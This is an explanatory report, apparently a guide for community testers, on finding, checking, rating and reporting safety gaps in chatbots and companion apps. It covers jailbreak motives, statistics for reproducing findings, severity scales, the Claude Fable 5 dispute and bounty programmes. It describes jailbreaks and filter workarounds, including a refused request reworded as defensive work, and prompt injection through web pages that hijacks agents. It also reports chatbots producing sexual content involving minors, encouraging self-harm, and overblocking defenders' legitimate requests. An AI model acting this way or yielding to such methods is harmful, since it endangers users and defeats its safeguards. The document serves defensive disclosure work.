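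Interviewees mentioned curiosity and fun more than any other reason. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another challenged friends and family to get a chatbot to suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. The same person had once hoped for a fight between two fictional characters but preferred the scene that resulted, in which the characters discussed their feelings and hugged.

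Some people wanted an audience. One interviewee posted a ChatGPT rewrite of a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. People who tested models at work, or hoped to, were partly motivated by money. "I want somebody to hire me to do this", one of them said. Paid programmes such as OpenAI's have since given outsiders another way to earn money, within the limits the programmes set.

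Others worried about safety, though they disagreed about what was dangerous. One interviewee wanted to discredit the idea that OpenAI had its models under control but saw little harm in a chatbot that says racist things. Another described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories, much like the family story app. The interviewee explained a weakness in the site to someone else, who tried it, and the site started producing pictures of people being beheaded. The account served as a warning, but the test apparently left those pictures on a site for children.

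Other users want what the product refuses to give them. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, roughly 120 people said they were seeking particular information, about as many as named entertainment or testing the limits. This motive is easy to miss in the interviews by Inie and colleagues. They define the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who discussed it openly, and they admit that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. Their study explains a visible community well but doesn't show how much jailbreaking has worse purposes.

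Users' motives affect which gaps become known, though not whether a gap is real. People who want an audience look for output that is funny or shocking in a single screenshot. Someone who gets around a filter to read sexual content has good reason to keep quiet, because a report might lead the company to close the gap.

### Characters that break the rules themselves

On a character platform, a character's name, greeting or description can break the rules before anyone has sent it a message. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected user-written text for 5.8 million Character.AI chatbots and examined 2,468 of them closely. Of the 1,468 most popular, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user and 22% included violence or abuse.

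Much of this, including the mafia bosses, is conventional romantic fiction and need not break any rule, but some of it is harder to excuse. Fewer than a quarter of the popular chatbots stated an age, but 21% of those that did included a character aged 13 to 17. The researchers also found descriptions that suggested intimacy between a minor and an adult, such as a pupil and a teacher. Reporting such a description may take persistence, since the chatbot the researchers reported for the word "pedophile" was still online several months later.

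The researchers studied what creators wrote to see how they wanted a chatbot to behave, and 2,078 Reddit posts to see how chatbots did behave. Some users complained that characters became flirtatious in scenes between parents and children, or proposed marriage after one compliment. Complaints that the filters blocked a cuddle or a kiss, or cut off a reply halfway through, were far more common, and some of these users asked for ways round the filters. Others traded tips and showed off their results. "The filter is broken" can therefore mean that it blocks too little or too much, so a company that counts complaints without reading them will learn very little.

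Users disagreed about who was responsible when a chatbot misbehaved. Some blamed the creator for not knowing how to build a character. Some creators accepted this and took their chatbots offline to rework them, while other creators warned in the greeting that they couldn't fully control what the character said. Other users asked what the person chatting had done to provoke it, or suspected that the chatbot had learned bad behavior from strangers. Still others blamed Character.AI.

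Most of these views are partly right, since the creator, the user and the company all contribute to the text. But a user who blames the creator for a swearing captain may complain to the creator and never tell the company, even if the same weakness affects every captain on the platform.

### Jokes, alarm and screenshots

Users can post harmful outputs without anybody treating them as a safety problem. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots people posted on Reddit forums for companion apps in 2022 and 2023. An automated moderation tool gave 27% of the conversations a high score for sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content.

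They then looked at how forum members replied when a chatbot's message was harmful. Humour and entertainment was the largest theme, covering just over a quarter of the topics they identified. In one case, a chatbot produced a sexual fantasy involving a minor, and the replies with the most votes praised the app.

This finding is real but limited, because a quarter of topics is not a majority of replies and people also joke about things that disturb them. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) summarises another analysis, by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, of more than 3,300 Reddit posts about romantic AI companions. Most of those posts were about technical problems, moderation, and unwanted or disturbing behaviour by the chatbot. Fabes also collected 5,504 posts from July 2026. Among the posts about the poster's own companion, about a fifth dealt with matters such as lost memories and changes in personality.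 Users of these apps notice when something goes wrong, and they often describe it at length.

Chu and colleagues also say that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their published counts are less one-sided. Users produced more of the harmful content in the first message of a screenshot, but by the second message chatbots had overtaken them for sexual, violent and harassing content. A typical screenshot shows only about five messages, so it leaves out whatever led up to them, including any earlier provocation by the user.

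Patches can also hurt users who weren't testing the product. Fabes recalls that in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. Users described grief and betrayal, moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources, and the company began restoring the roleplay within weeks. People who report gaps in companion apps can expect the fixes to upset some other users.

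### A structured test from outside

A planned test can at least record how much testing it took to find a problem, while screenshots can't show how often the problem happens. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American advocacy group, ran such a test on Character.AI with another group, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children talked to 50 chatbots for a total of 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*, these included sexual, manipulative, violent and racist exchanges.

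The hours spent and the number of chatbots tested make the test much more informative than a collection of screenshots. But the two groups used their own definition of harmful, and an exchange can be bad for a child without breaking Character.AI's rules, so their total of 669 is not a count of safety gaps. The rate also depends on which 50 chatbots the researchers picked and how they steered the conversations. The test is good evidence that a child could quickly run into harmful material, but weaker evidence of how often children did.

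A lone user should not copy the method, given the legal risks of posing as a child.

Character.AI later restricted chatting to adults, according to *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*, an article on the campaigners' sister site, ParentsTogether. The test wasn't the only pressure on the company, since parents had also filed lawsuits and Common Sense Media had published its own research. It is unclear how complete the change was, because the community guidelines that ConductAtlas captured in May 2026 still described a separate model for users under 18.

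### Organised exercises compared with everyday use

Organisers sometimes invite the public to attack models under agreed rules. The hacker convention DEF CON held such an exercise in 2023, with models from several companies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes it among six case studies, and in the other five a company was testing its own model. DEF CON's participants had permission to attack the models, which a user who jailbreaks a chatbot at home usually lacks.

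Later exercises drew people from outside hacker conventions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online qualifying round. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three models. Singapore organised another exercise, on bias, across nine countries and languages.

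The main advantage of an organised exercise is that the organisers count the failures. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of those solved the opening task, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. On a forum, those who solved the last task would have posted their success, and the rest would probably have said nothing. Because the organisers built the puzzles, the percentages apply only to the contest, not to any product that people use.

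Unlike everyday users, organisers also have to decide beforehand what to test. They are unlikely to have a chatbot play a strict but loving grandmother in Welsh for six weeks, but a user somewhere is probably doing that. Users also get to new products quickly. Inie and colleagues note that public accounts of failures appeared within hours of each big company's release of a new language model. There is no good substitute for large numbers of people using a product for their own reasons when it comes to testing unusual uses, less common languages and new features.

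The people who post these examples can't say how many attempts or conversations they were drawn from. Ten screenshots of a swearing captain might come from twenty conversations or from two million. Only the company has the full count, unless a tester runs a fixed number of attempts and records every result.

Everyday testing also tends to miss harm that builds up gradually. The chatbot characters that went along with stopping antidepressants did so only after a long conversation, and perhaps no single message would have looked shocking on Reddit. If a companion chatbot agrees a little too readily with a lonely person every night, that person has no single message to screenshot and may even like the agreement.

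Some users never post about the gaps they find. Women made up 42% of Grosse and Ebert's respondents but only 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. Inie and colleagues approached twelve testers who were not men, and four agreed to talk. These figures don't show that women run into fewer gaps, since women may be less inclined to push back or to discuss it with strangers. A teenager whose companion has started making sexual remarks has stronger reasons to stay silent, including embarrassment and the fear that a parent will delete the app.

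## Checking that a finding is real and how serious it is

A screenshot of the captain swearing doesn't show how often this happens, whether the user's wording caused it, or whether it breaks a rule. A tester can answer these questions with a few checks before asking anyone else to spend time on a report.

### The checks in order

The tester should first find the exact rule and copy it out, with the date of the version. Companies change their rules, and a policy that takes effect on 20 November doesn't govern a conversation from the week before. If the rule is vague, such as a promise to keep stories "suitable for families", the tester has to decide what would break it and write that down before running any tests. For the captain, any swear word from a fixed list might be a breach, a word half hidden by asterisks might be borderline, and "barnacle" might be acceptable.

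The tester should next record the product, whether they used the app or the website, the type of account, the model version if the product displays one, the date and time, the language, and any age or content settings. They should also save the full text of every request and reply. If a custom character is involved, they need a copy of its whole profile, because its creator can edit or delete it at any time. The tester should switch memory off or record that it was on, because a captain character that remembers three months of coarse jokes with one user may swear far more readily than it would with a stranger.

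MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, wants attacks in its jailbreak benchmark to be reproducible so that others can validate them independently. A community tester can't fully meet that standard, because the company may change the product the next day. But if the tester provides the exact text and times, the company can at least look for the conversation in its logs.

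The tester then repeats the request, each time in a new conversation. Once the captain has sworn, the model is more likely to make him swear again, because his first oath is part of the text it is continuing. Twenty replies from one long conversation are therefore much weaker evidence than one reply from each of twenty conversations. The tester should choose the number of attempts in advance.

The tester also needs a control, which is the same request without the alteration, sent the same number of times. If the captain swears just as often when the user asks plainly, the clever wording isn't the cause. The app still has a safety gap, and probably a worse one, because anybody can run into it. The "Do Anything Now" study needed such a control because one of the models it tested answered many of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak. It is best to alternate the plain and altered requests,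 because otherwise a product update halfway through could look like an effect of the wording.

Benchmarks also compare a system's performance under attack with its performance in ordinary use. MLCommons calls the drop under attack the "resilience gap", and all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack.

A second person should then judge the replies against the written standard, preferably without knowing which request produced which reply. Someone who has spent an evening trying to make the captain swear will tend to read ambiguous replies as swearing. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study of two of Anthropic's models, used three other models as judges and took the majority verdict. They reviewed only the apparent successes, which removes false alarms but can't recover a success that the first check missed. If there are only forty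 short replies, a friend can read them all. The friend should know beforehand what sort of material it is, and the tester should report borderline cases separately.

The tester should stop after the planned number of attempts, because carrying on until the numbers look impressive biases the result. For upsetting material, five attempts may be enough, since five successes out of five already suggest a true success rate above roughly 57%.

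### A worked example

Suppose the altered request makes the captain swear in 7 of 20 fresh conversations and the plain request does so in 0 of 20. The observed rate for the altered request is 35%, but another twenty attempts could easily give four successes or ten. The Wilson interval, a standard method that copes well with small samples, gives a range of true rates that fit the result. For a proportion p from n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

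(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 20, this becomes (0.446 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or about 18% to 57%. The tester can say that the gap is real and fairly frequent, but not that it appears "a third of the time". This can matter because some bounty programmes only accept findings that reproduce often enough.

The control makes chance an unlikely explanation. If the two requests were equally likely to produce swearing, all seven responses with swearing would come from the altered request only about 0.4% of the time.

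A user who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next, a 35% success rate gives someone who tries five times a 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 35% gives a range of about 63% to 98%.

Real attempts may not be independent. If a user rewords the request in the same conversation, the earlier refusal remains in the context, and a company may restrict an account after several violations. The rate may also vary between users, so that the request nearly always works on one type of account and never on another. The interval covers only chance variation for the wording, character and day tested.

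Suppose the company announces a fix, and the tester repeats the altered request 20 times and it fails every time. Something has almost certainly changed, because a request that still worked 35% of the time would fail 20 times in a row only about once in 5,500 sets of 20. But the gap may not be closed. A request with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 times in about one set in twenty, so 14% is the upper limit at 95% confidence (one-sided). At that rate, a user who tries five times has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Bringing the limit below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a single success, so the company should do that testing.

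The same calculation applies to the control. Its 0 of 20 doesn't prove that the plain request never works.

### Why the best of thirty wordings needs a new test

Most testers try many wordings before they find one worth reporting, and the success rate they measure for it is partly luck. If a tester tries thirty wordings five times each, and each has a true success rate of 10%, any single wording has only about an 8% chance of succeeding two or more times. The chance that at least one of the thirty does so is about 92%. The tester will then believe that this wording works at least 40% of the time, although its true rate is 10%, like the others.

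The tester can correct for this by rerunning the most successful wording and counting only the new attempts. In this example, twenty new attempts would produce about two successes. The report should give the new figure and the number of wordings tried, since the company may want to know that the other twenty-nine had little effect.

### Judging severity

How serious a gap is depends on the harm it could cause and how heavily the product is used, not just on how often attempts to trigger it succeed. A family story app that swears in 35% of attempts will annoy some parents. But a companion app that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts in one conversation out of a thousand could produce many dangerous replies a day if people have a million conversations on it daily.

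How serious a finding is depends mostly on who gets hurt and how badly. The flaw may harm the user, a third person such as a classmate in a doctored photograph, or nobody. Some harm passes quickly, but an intimate picture can circulate for years.

How serious a finding is also depends on how much the output adds to what a search would give. Instructions for a prank add almost nothing if they are on the first page of search results. This test works well for information but less well for output that a search can't provide, such as messages written to a lonely teenager in the voice of someone they trust.

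The seriousness of a gap also depends on how many characters and rules it affects, how little skill the method needs and how easily other people will find it. A wording that makes one captain character swear once is less serious than one that makes every character ignore every rule. A gap that users reach by chatting normally needs no skill. A method already circulating on Discord is more urgent than one that only the tester knows.

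How much the other considerations matter depends on how serious the harm is. If nobody is hurt, it hardly matters how easy the gap is to find. But a gap that could cause grave enough harm may need attention the same day, even if it appears only in narrow circumstances and can't be reproduced reliably.

### Claude Fable 5: a dispute over severity

In June 2026, an AI model went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Fable stronger safeguards and limited Mythos to selected partners.

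*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get information from Fable that its safeguards were supposed to withhold, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

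That evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Early reports differed on whose finding had prompted the order. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) repeated the Wall Street Journal's attribution to Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Amazon and at least five other companies had called officials. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentioned Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher". Anthropic later named only the Amazon report. It is also unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. *How a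 warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Anthropic and government officials disagreed about how serious the finding was. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said the flaws Fable had identified were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

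The administration also objected to Anthropic's response. According to Nolan, White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side complained that the government had given it 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. This is the right comparison to make, although Anthropic ran it itself and had the most to lose. It works like the tester's control, with a weaker model in place of the plain request.

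The best-informed outside support came from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports. Anthropic had given her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had reworded a refused request as ordinary defensive work, then used several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. She did not consider this a bypass. Dozens of other experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, but she acknowledged that they had not yet read the report, so their signatures add little evidence about this finding.

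Anthropic probably had the better case on what the report demonstrated, but the officials were partly worried about what else the method might do. If it gets a powerful model to do something a weak model can also do, it might also work on tasks the weak model can't do. Comparing the models on the same easy tasks can't rule that out. Someone would have to try the method on tasks that only the powerful model can manage. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos, though its post doesn't describe such a test in any detail.

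Anthropic ended the standoff by training a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, but Anthropic did not publish a figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found the first version too restrictive. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

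Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence that it could be meaningfully fixed, but the extra refusals support her prediction that defenders would be worse off. In a later post, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

A separate test suggests that the safeguards were strong by the end of July. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while it broke the safeguards of two rival models for under $300 each. FAR.AI tested Fable after the new filter was in place, so the result doesn't show who was right in June.

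### A scale built for cyber misuse

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable through HackerOne. The draft has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
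| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on one narrow target | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist work | The technique is already public |

Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

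Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. By that logic and Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0 as well. This makes the scale less neutral than it may appear, because its most important axis uses the argument that Anthropic had just made to the government. However, Amazon helped draft the scale, and the argument is reasonable for software flaws.

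The fact that people could do the same harm without the product is a poor reason to dismiss much of what community testers find. Suppose an image generator turns an ordinary photograph of a real woman into a nude. Other apps can already do this, so the capability gain is arguably zero, and a tester who scores only that gain would stop there. But the image humiliates her even if another app could have made it. Scoring only capability gain also misses the harm in harassment, because a bully can write a cruel message without help. A chatbot adds quantity, writing perhaps a hundred messages in ten minutes, each in a different voice.

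Self-harm advice fits the scale even less well, because the scale is built around an attacker who uses the model against somebody else, and here the person typing is at risk. Comparing the advice with existing tools makes some sense for facts about methods, but not for a companion app that tells a user that nobody would miss them.

The other three axes are more useful. Discoverability carries over almost unchanged, and a character that is public by default should score high on it. Ease also carries over if it means how readily an ordinary user gets the output, including by accident. The captain would score high here too, because a user with a 35% chance of getting the output on each try has about a 58% chance of getting it within two tries. Breadth needs a small change. A scale for content should count the people exposed as well as the kinds of task, because a tool that undresses anyone in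 any photograph performs only one task but can be used against everybody.

A version for content would therefore need to start from something else, such as how badly the output would hurt the person it reaches or depicts. Uplift could still count when the output is a set of instructions.

More recent work hasn't filled this gap. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual scale for rating software flaws. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum's framework also deals with attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards.

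*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed four axes of its own shortly before Fable's return. Three roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over a long conversation or a long automated task. That could help with companion apps, where a safeguard may hold for ten messages and fail after two hundred. CNAS also wants the government to reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before rating it. Nobody appears to have done this publicly before the June order.

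### A scale built for content

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks by the prohibited content they produce. Its score runs from 0 to 10, and 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, for "retargetability", is the share of tested subjects on which it works. FD is the average fidelity of the successful outputs, meaning how fully they deliver the prohibited content. In the example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

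Unlike Anthropic's draft, the formula doesn't lower the score when the content is available elsewhere. It is also easy to check, since two people with the same test results will get the same score. But the formula has no term for harm. Suppose the captain's oath works on one company's product out of five and one model out of ten, can't be adapted to any other subject, and comes out in full every time it works. It would score 3.65, the same as a gap with identical figures that lets one image app produce nudes of real people.

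The formula also leaves out how often an attempt succeeds, because fidelity is an average over successful attempts only. A request that works 7 times in 20 can get the same score as one that works every time.

0DIN's scoring is also limited by the subjects it measures. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists several, including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. A program can score replies on these subjects by checking for specific prohibited details. Cruelty to a particular person is much harder to score this way, because a sentence that one reader takes as harmless banter may devastate another.

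0DIN's score is most useful for techniques that work across several companies' products. For a gap in a single app, a tester will usually do better to give the success rate with its confidence interval, then describe in plain words who could be hurt, how badly and how easily.

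## Where to report a gap and what the report should contain

Only the company that runs a product can change its safeguards, so a report should normally go to that company first. The user may still have to choose between a button, a form, an email address and several programmes with different rules. Outside bodies become useful when the company doesn't answer, several companies have the same gap or the content is illegal.

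| What the user has found | Where to send it first | Where else it may need to go |
|---|---|---|
| One bad reply, not tested further | The product's report button | Usually nowhere |
| A repeatable content gap in one product | The company's safety address or content form | The developer of the underlying model |
| The same gap in several companies' products | Each company, perhaps through FLARE-AI | CERT/CC, if the companies need a coordinator |
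| A way to read another user's data or hijack their assistant | The company's bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | CERT/CC, if the company doesn't respond |
| A jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons | The developer's private bounty, or a short note to its safety address asking for a secure way to send details | Other affected developers, if no NDA forbids it |
| A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that helps with cyberattacks | Anthropic's open channel on HackerOne | Other affected developers |
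| A sexual image of a real person | The company's form for illegal content | The police |
| Apparent CSAM | A national hotline | The company, with a written note only |

### Report buttons and safety addresses

Using a report button takes a few seconds and shows the company the exact reply. That is enough for a parent whose birthday invitation came back with a severed hand on it. The button works badly for reporting a gap that a user has tested, because it rarely leaves room to explain how the reply came about or how often it appears.

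*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) covers two reporting tools in Google's products, neither of which let users describe a jailbreak method. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards in July, tried both. Under the thumbs-down button, they could label a reply "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but Google did not acknowledge their report and they could not track it. The second tool, a form for legal problems, included a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country and a notice that submitting the form didn't guarantee any action.

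OpenAI has a separate web form for content that breaks its rules. The form doesn't accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues counted 12 to 15 fields on it, six to nine of them required, and found no process for sharing reports with other organisations or making them public.

An email to a company's safety address has room for a full report, but the sender may hear nothing back. SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs reports of "model issues" to such an address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

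Somebody at the company may have acted on the finding without answering the email, but Barton-Cooper couldn't tell, and a finding that serious deserved a reply from a person. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known risk could help someone who later sues them. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it explains this case.

They also say they have had to approach people they knew inside companies to get attention for their findings. Most community testers have no such contacts, so the best they can do is ask for a reference number, keep a dated copy and write again after a couple of weeks. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre said that neither emailing a developer quietly nor shaming it on social media ensures a fix.

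### What companies' policies accept

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies drawn from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They checked each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web. They found no channel at 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address.

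Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them, and of the 22 that mentioned harmful or insecure output, 10 did. Reports of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, were accepted more often, by 10 of 14 policies. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it.

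Piao and colleagues observe that companies are more willing to accept a report about a broken security property than one about a "jailbreak". If a gap in the story app also lets one user read another's private stories, the report should lead with that. Calling the gap a security breach when it only makes the captain swear will waste the reader's time.

These figures cover written policies in mid-2025, before some of the programmes described below existed. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI flaw under its general terms, and 115 companies had such policies or platforms. Gartner's lists also cover business software, so they are a poor sample of companion apps. The researchers' preliminary look at smaller companies that build on other people's AI suggested that these companies had not yet adopted explicit policies on AI flaws.

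That last group includes many of the products that community testers use. If the story app runs on a rented model, its users may not know whose model it is, and the app's owner may not be able to retrain it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or say which models they use and where to report flaws in them. Until more companies do so, a tester should write to the app's owner first, because the owner controls the filters and the character's instructions. A tester who knows which company developed the model can then report the flaw to that company too, noting that it was found through another company's app.

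About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI said how soon the company would respond, and a similar share offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 31% and 18% of policies that did not mention AI. The study did not measure whether companies kept these promises.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues found that the most common reason companies gave for rejecting AI reports was the lack of a demonstrable impact, which appeared in eight companies' policies. Seven companies said the behaviour was to be expected of a model, five said such problems were hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch them. Google added that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

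The argument about patches is partly right. OpenAI's policy said that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate faults that it can fix directly, and Google's said that a complete remedy may be infeasible. A company that paid for every new wording could pay for the same weakness many times over. But a partial fix is still worth having. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 supports their point for one technique, if the company's own figure of over 99% is right. Piao and colleagues conclude from OpenAI's and Google's statements that companies are selling products they admit they can't fix directly.

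Google's point about a user's own session holds when an adult gets a private character to swear. It doesn't hold when the character is public, when the picture shows a classmate, or when the user is the person at risk, such as when a companion app encourages them to self-harm.

When a gap can't be reproduced every time, the report can give a success rate. OpenAI already accepts inconsistent results in one part of its Safety Bug Bounty, where an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least half the time. The captain's success rate of 7 in 20 would be too low.

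Piao and colleagues recommend separate safety channels and better tracking, rather than asking companies to include content problems in their bounties. They found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, while only 5% of companies accepted such reports as vulnerabilities. The 41% comes from a database that relies heavily on the news, which probably covers offensive chatbots more than leaky servers. Even so, the mismatch is large, and a separate channel would suit most community testers better than a bounty designed for security researchers.

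### The main developers' programmes

OpenAI runs two public bounties on the platform Bugcrowd. The older one, the Security Bug Bounty, pays for software vulnerabilities and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI raised its rewards in November, and a single exceptional finding can earn up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The increase applies to security findings, so a user who reports a content gap shouldn't expect to benefit from it.

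OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of three broad kinds of problem. The largest category covers agents, AI products that act on a user's behalf. For example, a malicious web page might trick ChatGPT's agent into leaking the user's data. The other two are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to bypass its account controls. The program excludes jailbreaks, as well as content-policy bypasses that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

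OpenAI considers exceptions case by case for flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" and have specific remedies. Someone who finds that a custom assistant encourages self-harm might qualify if they can show how a user would come to harm and suggest a particular change. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the problem must also be consistently reproducible, and any account used as the victim must be the researcher's own test account. OpenAI will not pay for general product suggestions. The content form is therefore the realistic choice for most content gaps in ChatGPT.

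OpenAI runs a private programme that pays for one kind of jailbreak. In July 2026 it made its biology contest permanent, with applications open all year (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, must already have a ChatGPT account, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. The reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats the programme's set challenge rose from $25,000 to $50,000, and OpenAI may pay less for partial success. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope at that point. Users who come across a worrying biology answer in ChatGPT can't report it through this programme unless OpenAI admits them.

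Anthropic's rules depend on the type of jailbreak. Participants in its bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons must also be accepted and sign an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Its channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to everyone but pays nothing. People who report through that channel don't sign an NDA, may tell other developers about the same jailbreak, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

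Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the government's order against Fable had given it a strong reason to look responsible. They may be right about the timing, but details of a biological jailbreak could also be harder to publish safely, so the two subjects needn't have the same rules.

For other kinds of finding, Anthropic has a vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne. Piao and colleagues quote it as "actively" seeking reports on the safety of its models, and Longpre and colleagues found that its form accepts anonymous reports. This is in tension with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a person outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a weapons jailbreak. But inviting reports doesn't guarantee that the right team will read them, which is a large part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint.

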